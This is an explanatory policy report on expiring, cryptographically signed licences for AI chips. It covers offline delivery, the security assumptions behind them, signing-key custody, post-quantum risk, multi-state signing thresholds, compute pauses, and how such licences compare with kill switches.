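Intel On Demand was closer to a chip licence, because the processor itself checked a signed file. Intel sold server processors with some of their special-purpose circuits switched off and charged customers to switch them on. *Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022) explains that software writes a key certificate into the processor's internal memory. The processor uses this key to authenticate a second file, which activates the feature. The customer can then read out a certificate of the processor's state.

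Intel On Demand didn't require the server to be online. Under the procedure in Lenovo's *Enabling Intel On Demand Features*, the customer reads the processor's ID number, enters it on a website with an authorisation code and the server's serial number, downloads an activation key and installs it. This is almost the same as collecting device IDs and carrying in licences, except that the customer does it once for each purchase. Lenovo's *Troubleshooting & FAQs* lists error messages for a key with the wrong processor ID and for a key that the processor already has.

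Intel has already sold processors with several parts of offline licensing built in. Its licence format includes a 64-bit licence ID, the processor's ID and a list of features. A licence can be a one-time upgrade or a metered one, for which the processor counts time in one-second units by default. The processor can also attest to its licences and meter readings.

However, the licence format includes no expiry date or minimum firmware version. Without a licence, the processor still worked normally and lacked only the extra features, so Intel On Demand couldn't have forced anybody to update. It also seems unsuited to frequent renewal. New features start working only after the server is switched off and on again, the processor limits how many licences it will accept between restarts, and its licence memory can be updated only a limited number of times, with warnings at 50%, 75% and 90% of that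 limit.

Intel has probably stopped offering its pay-as-you-go chip licensing. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the software project in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Customers had objected to paying a second time for circuits already inside their processors. The reported cause was unpopularity rather than a technical failure, but buyers could also resent needing a governance licence to use a chip they have already paid for.

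### When the normal channel fails

The site has to prepare for the emergency routes that Petrie suggests, a satellite link or a person carrying a storage device. Its staff need a tested receiver or an approved drive, and the issuer needs to know who may collect licences. The local server that distributes licences also needs a backup. NVIDIA lets customers link as many as nine licence servers, so that another takes over if one fails.

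A power cut is the hardest case for a design that uses nonces. It restarts every chip, which erases their allowances, and it may also cut the normal connection to the issuer. A site with 10,000 chips and 1,000 blocks per chip would then have to send 160 MB of nonces and receive 640 MB of licences before any chip could work. A one-megabit-per-second satellite link would take 21 minutes to send the nonces and 85 minutes to receive the licences. If every block used ML-DSA-65, receiving the licences would take about three days, so sending somebody with a drive would be quicker.

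With licences signed in advance, each chip would load a spare as soon as the power returned. If there were no spares, the same link could deliver new licences for the whole site, about 1 MB in total, in eight seconds.

The issuer could leave an emergency set of licences, each allowing perhaps one week of use, with someone the operator doesn't control, such as an inspector who lives nearby. Keeping spare licences at the site gives a dishonest operator extra time on old firmware. The inspector would release a licence only when the normal channel had failed, and the issuer would have to replace the set whenever it raised the minimum firmware version. Otherwise, an operator could stage a breakdown to get another week on the old firmware.

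## What must be secure for a licence to bind

A licence restrains a chip's operator only if the chip enforces it, no matter how the licence is delivered. Enforcement depends on the chip's hardware, its firmware, and two private keys that the issuer and the manufacturer must keep secret. In the 2024 paper, Petrie examined how each could fail.

| What must hold | What the issuer loses if it doesn't |
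|---|---|
| The chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and nothing older than its stored minimum | Everything, since the operator can run firmware with no licence check |
| Nobody can change a device ID | Control over how many chips one licence runs |
| Nobody can alter the stored counters | The one-time use of licences, and the block on old firmware |
| The meter is accurate | Some or all of the time limit |
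| The stop works | Any effect from expiry |
| The issuer's private key stays secret | Control over who gets a licence, and for which firmware |
| The manufacturer's private key stays secret | Everything, since a thief can sign firmware with no licence check |

Some of these failures are much worse than others. A meter that misses 5% of use stretches a 90-day licence to about 95 days, which an issuer could accept. But if the chip keeps running after its licence expires, even an accurate meter doesn't help.

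The number of chips a failure affects also matters. Petrie gives priority to attacks that are cheap enough to repeat on thousands of chips. If a specialist needed a full day to unlock one chip by altering its hardware, ten specialists working 250 days a year would unlock 2,500 chips a year, or 2.5% of a leading developer's 100,000. An attack using a software flaw shared by every chip could unlock all 100,000 in days. This is why Petrie rates signed firmware, rollback protection and protected memory as highly important, and tamper protection and duplicate meters as of medium importance.

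### A flaw in the licence check

Requiring a minimum firmware version can't force operators to fix a flaw that lets them skip the licence check, because the flawed code enforces that requirement. Operators who don't know about the flaw, or wouldn't exploit it, will install the fixed version, but those who are exploiting it will keep the flawed one.

Releasing a fix can temporarily make the flaw easier to exploit, because specialists can compare the two firmware versions and see roughly what changed. An operator who learns of the flaw this way with weeks left on a licence may be able to use it to avoid ever updating.

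If a separate security module checks the licence, as CNAS proposes, its code can be small enough for engineers to attempt formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Petrie and Aarne report that NVIDIA's chips contain 10 to 40 small processors for jobs such as security, and that the security code on them appears to be formally verified. Such a proof does not rule out tampering with the circuits that run the code.

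Finding flaws before operators do also helps. Petrie wants outside researchers to attack the design, because a manufacturer may care more about low cost and happy customers than about security, and suggests paying people who report flaws privately. CNAS recommends starting with a public prize for flaws in the security features of today's AI chips. The rewards may have to be large. At $2 per chip per hour, a flaw that let an operator run 10,000 otherwise idle chips for 90 days would be worth about $43 million to that operator. Many researchers would never sell to such a buyer, but a single willing seller would be enough to cause the issuer a problem.

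### Firmware for existing chips

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a manufacturer could add offline licensing within a year to existing chips with the right features, which the H100 seems to have. According to the NVIDIA product brief that Petrie cites, a separate component checks the H100's firmware and can cancel keys.

No manufacturer is known to have released such firmware since. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne still wrote only that it "may be possible". The estimate could still be right, because it was for a manufacturer that wanted to do the work. Petrie thought manufacturers might want to if doing so let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. Evidently that incentive hasn't been strong enough so far, or governments haven't offered it clearly enough.

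The weakness of a firmware design is that it relies on a single check in each chip. Petrie and Aarne warn that secure boot doesn't fully resist physical attacks, and that interference at start-up can sometimes make an invalid signature pass. Designers can reduce the risk by repeating important steps and comparing the results. But CNAS notes that commercial security features generally aren't built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

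*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that without security grounded in the hardware, there are many low-cost ways to undermine monitoring. Firmware that enforces licences is already partly grounded in hardware, since secure boot and rollback protection depend on the chip's circuits. That makes it stronger than ordinary software, but it inherits any weaknesses in those circuits, whose designers had other threats in mind.

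### Security blocks in new chips

An attacker normally has to succeed only once. Petrie's 2025 design tries to change this by using thousands of security blocks, most of which an attacker would have to get past without damaging the chip. Each block controls an operation that can be as simple as adding numbers or routing data.

The blocks are small because each does little. A compact circuit for checking an ECDSA signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator adds fewer than 100 gates, so Petrie rounds the total to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those in an H100.

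Having many blocks makes a physical attack more likely to ruin the chip. Suppose an attacker can disable any one block with a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip working. If the risk from each block is independent of the others, disabling 5,000 blocks would leave the chip working only about 0.7% of the time, or once in 150 attempts. But if all the blocks share a design flaw that an attacker can exploit without touching the hardware, having 10,000 of them is no better than having one.

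Petrie proposes putting several independently designed types of block on the same chip, so that an attacker would need to find a different flaw in each. The main type stores only public keys, so reading out its contents would not help an attacker. The security circuits would sit next to the circuits they control, so an attempt to alter one would be likely to damage the other.

The blocks also avoid much of the circular problem because they are circuits that don't run firmware, so a firmware flaw can't switch them off. An operator who stays on old firmware still needs new licences, and the issuer can require an attestation of the new version before granting them. This works only if the flaw doesn't also let the operator fake the attestation.

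However, nobody can repair a block after the chip leaves the factory. A flaw that lets operators bypass the blocks will stay in every chip already sold, and a different flaw could stop chips whose owners have valid licences. Petrie thinks designers can manage this risk as they do for the many other ready-made circuits in a chip, although thousands of blocks could complicate the layout. Petrie and Aarne add that spreading security circuits deeply through a chip makes the chip harder for outsiders to audit.

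The main drawback of built-in hardware is how long it would take. Petrie and Aarne's estimates add up to between 3.7 and 7.9 years, so if work started in December 2026, new chips would displace the old ones between August 2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, because old chips would stay competitive for longer.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the rest of the decade, so they also considered a compromise that would be quicker than redesigning the chip. Someone other than the chip's manufacturer could make a separate security processor and fit it to existing machines, perhaps in place of the network card, inside an enclosure that shows or resists tampering. However, an attacker would find it easier to separate this processor from the chip it is meant to control.

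### How hard will the operator try?

CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. An adversary here is anyone trying to get round the mechanism, such as an ordinary company avoiding a regulation. Except in the first row, the levels of effort in the table come from Petrie and Aarne's description of covert and open cheating. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Setting | Who might cheat, and how | What might be enough |
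|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | A cloud company that would delay an update but not break a lock | Firmware on existing chips |
| Covertly adversarial, company | A few trusted employees, who must avoid whistleblowers and inspectors | Firmware, seals that show tampering, and surprise inspections |
| Covertly adversarial, state | Hundreds of specialists, some of whom may have helped to design the chip | Built-in hardware, inspections and intelligence work |
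| Openly adversarial | A state that has left an agreement and can put thousands of experts on the problem | Possibly built-in hardware, and perhaps only for a time |

Companies can keep a secret even when many employees know it. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass pollution tests. A similar group could tamper with many chips, though it would still have to explain any that an inspector found altered or missing.

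A smuggler hides the chips from the issuer but doesn't need to hide any tampering, because no inspector will ever see them. Seals are therefore useless on smuggled chips, and the lock has to withstand tampering by itself, as it would against an openly hostile state. CNAS nevertheless suggests that licensing firmware could first be used on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling, as an extra precaution on exports that a government has already decided to allow. The suggestion makes sense only for that purpose.

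Even Petrie's 2025 design is aimed mainly at a non-state opponent, a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Petrie calls a state that openly attacks chips in its possession the "ambitious" case. Such a state may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography.

A determined state that holds the chips could plausibly break any lock on them before long. O'Gara and colleagues consider robust protection against tampering by well-resourced actors an open problem. Petrie and Aarne found four devices, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines, with the top physical rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for security hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, but researchers did break an older IBM device, and it is unclear how the current ones would fare against a state. A protective enclosure for an AI chip would also have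 to let out a great deal of heat.

The proposal's supporters have lowered their security requirements in response to such problems. The 2024 *flex HEGs memo* called it essential that there be no technically viable way round the check, even through highly sophisticated tampering. By 2025 Petrie and Aarne were asking only that most actors lose more by cheating than they gain, and they relied on inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to make up for weaknesses in the chip.

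This is a more sensible standard, but the paper's example is a poor one. It argues that inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention made secret violations harder. The convention has no standing system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. Making violations harder may not stop a state that wants something badly enough.

For forcing updates, though, the lock may not need to hold forever. If a state needs a year to find a way past its chips' security and apply it to 100,000 of them, those chips are idle or restricted for that year. Other states could use that time to respond, if they notice.

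### Keeping the signing keys

An attacker who steals the issuer's or the manufacturer's signing key doesn't need to break any chip's security. The manufacturer's key can be even more powerful than the issuer's. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip's firmware contains the issuer's public key, so anyone who can sign firmware can replace that key with their own. Petrie notes that an attacker could also persuade an employee of the manufacturer to sign modified firmware.

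If an attacker, a fire or a mistake destroyed every copy of the issuer's signing key, nobody could sign new licences for chips with the matching public key built in. Those chips would stop working permanently once their allowances ran out.

Petrie suggests requiring several signers, for example two-thirds of an approved group of regulators. The table shows why a threshold like this works well, assuming that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen and a 1% chance of being lost each year, and that these events are independent.

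| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one signer | 1% | 1% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring all three signatures protects best against key theft, but it triples the chance, compared with using a single key, that a lost key disables every chip. Requiring any two of the three makes both risks lower than with a single key. The risks would be much higher if the signers all used the same brand of equipment, since one flaw could then expose every key. The threshold also determines who can block a licence for political reasons, so security can't be the only consideration in setting it.

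Each signer would keep its key in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without revealing the key, and store encrypted backups in several distant places. Every backup makes loss less likely but gives thieves another target. Short licences also increase the risk of theft, because a key that signs licences every day has to be kept available, while a firmware key might sign a few releases a year and stay in a vault the rest of the time.

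Petrie also proposes a different key for each batch of chips. With a million chips in 20 equal batches, a thief with one key could unlock 50,000 of them instead of all of them, as long as the issuer didn't keep all 20 keys in one place. Separate batch keys are hard to combine with another feature of the 2025 design, which builds the public key into the pattern of the chip's circuits so that nobody can set it wrongly or change it later. Chips made from the same pattern would all have the same key. A manufacturer could solve this by building in 20 public keys and using fuses to permanently select one for each batch, but this adds a step that somebody could get wrong.

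Several signers would also need a way to check on each other. A signature proves that somebody used a key, but proving that nobody did is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think that proving a party had not signed a particular firmware update would probably take evidence from every device that holds that party's key. The same is true of licences, so the modules should log everything they sign in a record that their operators can't edit.

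### Signatures that nobody can change later

Keeping the signing key safe does not help if someone can forge signatures without it. On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found, while testing unreleased models, weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies name no algorithms, and say there is no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the US government's post-quantum standards. They nevertheless now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

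*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid and said it concerns algorithms now in use, but declined to name them.

Petrie's main security block relies on ECDSA, which is widely used and isn't one of the post-quantum standards. The public doesn't know whether it is affected. Anyone who learned to forge ECDSA signatures could write licences for every chip that relied on them, and nobody could change the circuits in chips already sold.

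If firmware checks the licences, the manufacturer can change the checking method by releasing a new version. But the licences are what force operators to update, so an operator who can forge them for version 7 has no need to install version 8. Secure boot also checks signatures, and if its method is built into the chip's hardware, an update can't replace it.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) raised this problem for government equipment on 2 December. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the agency warned that the algorithms behind firmware signatures "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". It also warned that buying devices without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly hardware replacement. Its list of actions, as given in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum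 Acceleration for National Security Systems*, includes ensuring that systems have enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms.

The usual advice, to make algorithms easy to replace, relies on the operator's cooperation. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this agility, rather than faith in any one algorithm, as the real measure of readiness. A bank or a government department wants its systems to be secure and will make the change when told to, but the operator of a licensed chip may prefer the broken algorithm. A message telling the chip to stop trusting ECDSA has to pass through the operator, who can discard it.

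Building in more than one signature method from the start is safer, and Petrie's mix of block types would do this. Suppose 2,000 of a chip's 10,000 blocks use a post-quantum method and the rest use ECDSA. An attacker who could forge ECDSA licences would still have to physically bypass the 2,000 post-quantum blocks. However, the chip would need valid licences for every type of block, so losing the key for any one type could disable it.

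A single post-quantum method wouldn't be a safe choice either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026, researchers using an AI model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No working system was affected. Anthropic later published a theoretical quantum attack on ML-DSA, one of the standardised methods. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky says the attack would need well over 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. No realistic computer could perform that many, so ML-DSA remains sound in practice. Lyubashevsky still advises organisations to consider hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics.

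In a hybrid scheme for chips, a block could accept a licence only if it has both an ML-DSA and an SLH-DSA signature, so a forger would have to break both. The two signatures would take up about 11 kB, against 64 bytes for ECDSA, and the block would need larger circuits to check them. Not every block would have to use a hybrid, but a chip whose design is settled in 2027 could still be in use in the mid-2030s, and a manufacturer that gave it only ECDSA would be relying on nobody breaking ECDSA before then.

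## Who signs, and what happens when the signers disagree

Whoever holds the issuer's private key decides which chips keep working and how new their firmware must be. The design papers mostly leave open who should hold it. Petrie (2025) treats the question as out of scope and mentions domestic regulators and treaty members only as options. CNAS (2024) describes a licence key that could come from the manufacturer or a regulator.

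### Manufacturer, regulator or group of states

| Issuer | Incentive | Speed | Scope for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Keep customers and sell chips | Fast, since it already writes the firmware | Favouring some customers, or pushing them to buy new chips |
| National regulator | Carry out its government's policy | Depends on its staff and budget | Cutting off a company or country for political reasons |
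| Group of states | Hold each other to an agreement | Slow, and slower as the group grows | Small for one state alone, larger for a majority acting together |

A manufacturer could probably start soonest, because it already keeps a record of its chips and runs servers that customers use. But it would have to refuse licences to its own customers. Petrie argued in 2024 that manufacturers probably shouldn't make licence decisions, because they would want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing. A manufacturer could also use the power to sell more chips, for instance by requiring a firmware version that it never releases for older models.

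Petrie therefore has the regulator decide on and sign licences, while the manufacturer only delivers them. Chip owners apply directly to the regulator, which doesn't have to run a delivery service for every data centre. This is probably the best arrangement within one country, though the manufacturer still controls when new firmware is ready.

A regulator may also be short of staff. Schneier on Security's *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance* argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, lacks the people, technology and funding for enforcement. Computers could sign routine renewals, so the shortage would matter most in unusual cases, such as when an operator asks for an exception or can't account for 200 chips. An overworked regulator might approve nearly everything, or leave honest operators waiting while their chips sit idle.

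A regulator that can refuse renewals can also attach conditions to them. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, quotes Tim Fist, one of the CNAS authors, on a possible rule that developers may deploy a model only if it scores above a threshold on a safety test. But a government could use the same power to make demands unrelated to safety, and could aim them at a single company.

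Sharing the decision among several states makes this kind of abuse harder. It might also suit manufacturers, who would prefer one multilateral standard to several national ones, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. However, nobody has built such a system, and Ansari rates cryptographic control by several parties as "speculative". The open questions Ansari lists include who chooses the signers and what happens when one doesn't respond.

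An unresponsive signer could cause frequent stoppages. Suppose five states sign licences, and each independently misses one renewal in a hundred. If all five must sign, about 4.9% of renewals fail, or two or three a year with weekly licences. If any three signatures are enough, about one renewal in 100,000 fails.

### All approvers sign an update, but fewer can extend it

The flexHEG proposal has the most detailed voting rules. These rules cover firmware that expires, but the same questions arise for licences. In the basic version that Aarne and Petrie describe, each chip's guarantee processor holds the public keys of a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs. All the approvers must sign a new firmware version before any chip will accept it, but a fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current version.

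Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for how the chip checks signatures. The chip computes a fingerprint of the new firmware and goes through the attached signatures one at a time. It skips a signature if the signer isn't on its list or if it has already counted a valid signature from that signer. It checks each remaining signature against the signer's public key, and accepts the firmware once it has counted enough valid ones. Unanimous approval requires one from every approver.

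If every approver must sign, the others can't impose a rule aimed at one of them. But the approver most willing to take risks then decides how strict the rules can be. Suppose three states want to cap training runs at 10<sup>25</sup>, 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The strictest cap they will all sign is 10<sup>27</sup>, but two votes out of three would be enough for 10<sup>26</sup>. Adding approvers protects more states, but it also slows agreement and makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate a lot of risk. Smaller states could share a single signature as a bloc, which would give them a reason to join.

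Aarne and Petrie also consider a system of votes, with more votes for some states than for others. A large enough majority could then slow down a type of chip or model that one state relies on, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules by themselves. If there are ten votes and an update needs seven, that takes four votes. (Their formula gives three, but the other seven votes would then be enough to pass the update.)

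Different updates could need different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. An update that changes the signers should need at least as many signatures as any other, or a small group could replace the signers and then approve any update it liked. Changing the signers also complicates delivery to air-gapped sites. If version 8 replaces one of the signers, a chip still on version 7 can't verify the new signer's signature on version 9, so the operator has to install version 8 first.

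Requiring everyone's signature is most dangerous when an update fixes a security hole. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a flaw affecting many chips and then refuses to sign any change. It could become the only state not bound by the rules, and extending the old firmware would only preserve the flaw. They think this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to many key states. A lower threshold for security fixes would help, but a chip can't check whether new code fixes a hole or adds a rule labelled as a fix.

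### Hostages and secret extensions

Suppose version 7 expires on 30 June and the approvers can't agree on version 8. If they have no way to extend version 7, every chip locks down on 1 July, so any approver can demand concessions in return for its signature. The worst case is a state that can bypass the lock on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign, which would disable everyone else's chips, and keep using its own.

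Letting one or two approvers extend version 7 removes much of this threat but makes cheating easier. All the approvers might sign a stricter version 8, and then one of them could secretly extend version 7 and keep using it in some of its own data centres. The chips there would accept the extension because its signature is genuine and they cannot detect that version 8 exists.

Let *n* be the number of approvers and *q* the number of signatures needed for an extension. Any *q* approvers can extend the old firmware in secret. If *b* approvers refuse to sign, *n* − *b* are left, and the extension fails when *n* − *b* is less than *q*. The smallest group that can block an extension therefore has *n* − *q* + 1 members. Adding the two group sizes gives:

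*q* + (*n* − *q* + 1) = *n* + 1

The total is fixed for a given number of approvers. If the designers raise *q* by one, a secret extension takes one more conspirator, but a blockade takes one fewer. For three approvers, the options are:

| Signatures needed (*q*) | Approvers needed to extend secretly | Approvers needed to block | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Any state can keep its own chips on old firmware |
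| 2 | 2 | 2 | Any two states can cheat or threaten the third |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Any state can let everyone's chips lock down |

If an extension requires two signatures, two states acting together can extend version 7 for themselves while the third state runs version 8, or they can refuse all extensions until the third state gives in.

A threat to refuse an extension is believable only if the states making it can bear the consequences, because their own chips would lock down too. Suppose state A has 70% of the chips, B has 25% and C has 5%. If B and C block an extension, A loses far more computing than they do. If C can block alone, it loses one chip for every 19 the others lose. The states with the least AI computing would therefore have the most credible threats, unless the others could retaliate in some other way.

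With five approvers and *q* = 3, it takes three states either to cheat or to block, which is safer than two. But if three of the five are close allies, they can do either on their own. New firmware would also need five signatures instead of three. With an even number of approvers, the number needed to cheat can't equal the number needed to block. With four, the designers must choose whether two can cheat and three can block, or the reverse.

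Limiting extensions would reduce both dangers. For example, the chip could accept only one 30-day extension of version 7 signed by a single approver. A cheat would gain at most 30 days, and honest negotiators would have 30 more days to agree before anything locked down. If they hadn't agreed by then, the hostage problem would return.

Licences signed by several governments involve the same choice. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could accept a licence signed by any one of several governments, or require signatures from a majority or from all of them. If one signature is enough, a chip stops only when every government refuses to sign, which protects owners well against abuse. But this rule can't force any of those governments to update, because each can sign licences for its own chips that keep the minimum firmware version at 7. If all must sign, no government can exempt itself,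 but any one of them can stop any chip.

### Attestation and signing devices

Attestation would expose some secret licence extensions, but not those for chips that a state says it has lost. Voluntary updates have the same limitation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state could rebuild confidence by letting others verify that it refuses to license its missing chips. But proving that nobody signed a licence is hard, and a state that hid 5,000 chips would presumably hide their licences too.

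Aarne and Petrie's more ambitious remedy is to restrict the signing equipment. Each approver's private key would sit inside a guarantee processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting updates or extensions. If a state's device had signed version 8 as item 41, the device could not then extend version 7 beyond the agreed changeover date. Other states could also request a signed report of the device's latest item number. If the number were 43 and they had seen only 41 items, they would know two were missing.

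This would work even against hidden chips, since they can't use an extension that nobody can sign. However, a backup device with a copy of the key could sign an extension the main device had rejected, unless the two always shared their records.

The state would probably also physically possess its signing device. Cheating on a large scale by tampering with chips might require altering thousands of them, but if *q* is 1, the state would have to defeat only one signing device, and could assign its best laboratory to the task. Keeping the devices in a jointly guarded building would help, though it could also give the guards a way to block signatures.

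Designers would also have to define carefully what counts as a conflict. Suppose the approvers extend version 7 until 30 September because talks have stalled, then agree on version 8 on 1 August. They granted the extension in good faith, but operators can still use it to stay on version 7 for another two months. Aarne and Petrie leave such details to further research. Until somebody builds such a device, the approvers would have to rely mainly on their choice of *q*, on attestation and on inspections.

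### Limits on the signers' power

If an expired chip falls back to a baseline ruleset instead of stopping, the signers cannot take away the uses that ruleset allows. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline might allow any computation on a cluster too small to be dangerous, and specific programs that authorities have permanently approved, such as a popular AI model with its safeguards in place.

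Disagreements would be much less damaging under a generous baseline, which would let most ordinary uses of AI continue after the firmware expired. The approvers might then not need lifetime extensions. States might also accept majority voting, since an outvoted state could fall back to the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

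The biggest drawback is that nobody can force owners to fix a flaw in the baseline. Suppose the baseline allows clusters of up to 64 chips, and somebody finds a way to make 100 such clusters work together without the chips detecting it. An operator with 6,400 chips could let its licences expire on purpose and train a large model in the fallback mode. The issuer couldn't force a fix by withholding licences, because the fallback mode doesn't need them.

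A baseline can also become too permissive without any flaw in its code. Better training methods could make 64 chips enough for something dangerous, or people could discover a harmful use for a model that authorities had approved permanently. Setting the limit very low avoids some of this risk but gives owners almost no protection. Someone also has to decide which programs qualify. If each state could approve its own programs, any of them could exempt itself from the common rules.

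States could instead agree on rules that limit what future updates can do. A chip could probably enforce a simple numerical rule, such as never blocking clusters of 64 chips or fewer. Writing code that recognises whether an update unfairly disadvantages a particular country would be far harder, and states are likely to fear that abuse most. An update could also get around the numerical rule by leaving the small clusters running but making them a hundred times slower, unless the rule covered speed as well. Any such rule has to sit in a part of the firmware that updates can't change, so any mistakes in it would be permanent.

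The simplest limit is to allow only updates that loosen restrictions, which is the effect of making updates voluntary. States then couldn't tighten a rule that proved too weak, compel owners to accept a security fix, or add new kinds of enforcement later.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, strict rules adopted after a serious AI incident would start with a pause in frontier research. States would first install the restricted chips in data centres that only run approved models, and research would move to such chips later. Owners would still have a strong reason to install updates that added safeguards, because research chips could be set to share advanced models only with chips that could attest to having those safeguards. That would put pressure only on companies that wanted the latest models.

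### The case for a veto

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that a veto over the whole AI industry might be desirable. Frontier AI could affect everyone and might threaten humanity's survival, so perhaps its development should continue only with the consent of all the major parties. A group that could block extensions might also use that power to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

This view is stronger than the word "hostage" suggests. If new rules need everyone's signature but a single state can extend the old ones, a state that prefers weak rules can refuse every update and keep extending the rules it has. If extensions also need everyone's signature, that state has to negotiate or its chips will stop working. This gives the most cautious approver as much bargaining power as the most reckless one.

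However, a state could use its veto for reasons other than safety. If it refused to sign because of a trade dispute or a border conflict, hospitals and businesses in every other country could lose AI services they depend on. Aarne and Petrie think the idea would be most feasible if the veto covered only research chips, while chips that run existing models fell back to a baseline ruleset. That would remove much of the harm to ordinary users, but some research would probably continue on the exempt chips, because developers also run existing models to test them and to produce training data.

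### Refusing renewals as a global pause

If enough signers refuse at the same time, expiring licences become a way to pause AI development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that a national regulator or treaty body could renew each chip's budget of operations automatically in normal times and stop renewing it in an emergency. Chips would then halt or slow severely as their budgets ran out. In a milder version from Petrie's 2024 paper, regulators delay licences broadly after finding very dangerous capabilities in a new AI system.

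A pause of this kind takes effect gradually. With 30-day licences, evenly spread renewals and no spares, about a third of the chips would stop within ten days and the last on day 30. If every chip had one spare licence, none would stop before day 30 and the last would run until day 60. An operator near the end of a dangerous training run might therefore finish it. A pause by one national regulator would also stop only the chips that depend on its licences, and developers elsewhere would carry on.

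*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Three include firmware-based offline licensing, four include kill switches, and four require an authority's approval before training. As a last resort, the paper itself proposes keeping all the chips in monitored facilities, where somebody can cut the power to a whole building from a single point. Cutting the power would be much faster than waiting for licences to expire, and it wouldn't depend on the security of each chip. But it requires knowing where the chips are and having people there who will carry out the order.

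*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) targets training more precisely. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require a coalition's approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using existing models, but the coalition would have to monitor chips closely enough to distinguish that use from training. Refusing every licence needs no such monitoring because it doesn't distinguish between uses, so it also stops harmless work unless the issuer makes exceptions or the chips have a baseline ruleset.

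The number of signatures a licence needs also determines who can start a pause and who can end it. Suppose five states sign licences. If one signature is enough, a pause starts only if all five refuse to sign, and any of them can end it by signing. If a licence needs three signatures and exactly three states refuse, any of those three can end the pause by signing. If a licence needs all five, one state can start a pause alone, and the pause lasts until that state signs again.

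## Is an expiring licence a kill switch? The dispute and the law

Whether a chip licence counts as a kill switch depends partly on what people mean by the term. It usually means a way for somebody other than the owner to disable a chip by sending it a command. A backdoor is a way into a chip that the owner doesn't know about. Someone who does know could use it to copy data, change the firmware or turn the chip off. A chip with an expiring licence stops when a new permission doesn't arrive, without anyone sending a command. The proposals also assume that the buyer knows about the licence from the start.

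Backdoors and kill switches can overlap. A manufacturer could advertise a kill switch, or secretly put a licence check in the firmware. Pointing out that a licence isn't a backdoor therefore deals only with secrecy, and not with whether anybody should be able to stop a customer's chips. Supporters don't always deny that stopping chips is the aim. The title of Petrie's 2025 paper, for example, includes the word "off-switches".

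### A theft, a quarrel and a closure

| Case | Kill switch | Backdoor | Chip licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief keeps a stolen chip offline | The chip keeps working | The chip keeps working unless somebody can reach it | The chip stops when its licences run out |
| A lawful customer's country quarrels with the issuer's | Connected chips can stop at once, and offline chips keep working | Connected chips can stop without explanation | All the customer's chips stop as their licences run out |
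| The issuer goes out of business | Chips keep working | Chips keep working, but the hidden way in remains | Every chip stops unless somebody takes over |

An expiring licence works better than a kill switch against a thief, because the thief can block a shutdown command by keeping the chip offline. If licences last 30 calendar days and the thief has no spare licences, a stolen chip will work for 15 days on average. In Petrie's designs it may not work at all, because unplugging a chip erases its allowance. To refuse renewal, the issuer still has to learn of the theft and recognise any request for that chip.

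The second case is harder to defend. Suppose a hospital group lawfully buys 1,000 licensed chips, and then its government falls out with the issuer's. A kill switch could stop the chips within seconds if they were online. With 90-day licences that the hospitals renew after two-thirds of the term, they would have at least 30 days to rent computers elsewhere, go to court or wait for the dispute to end. But the chips would still stop if the issuer kept refusing to renew. An expiring licence would also be harder to escape than a kill switch, because the hospitals could block a remote command by disconnecting the chips from the internet, but the licence would still run out.

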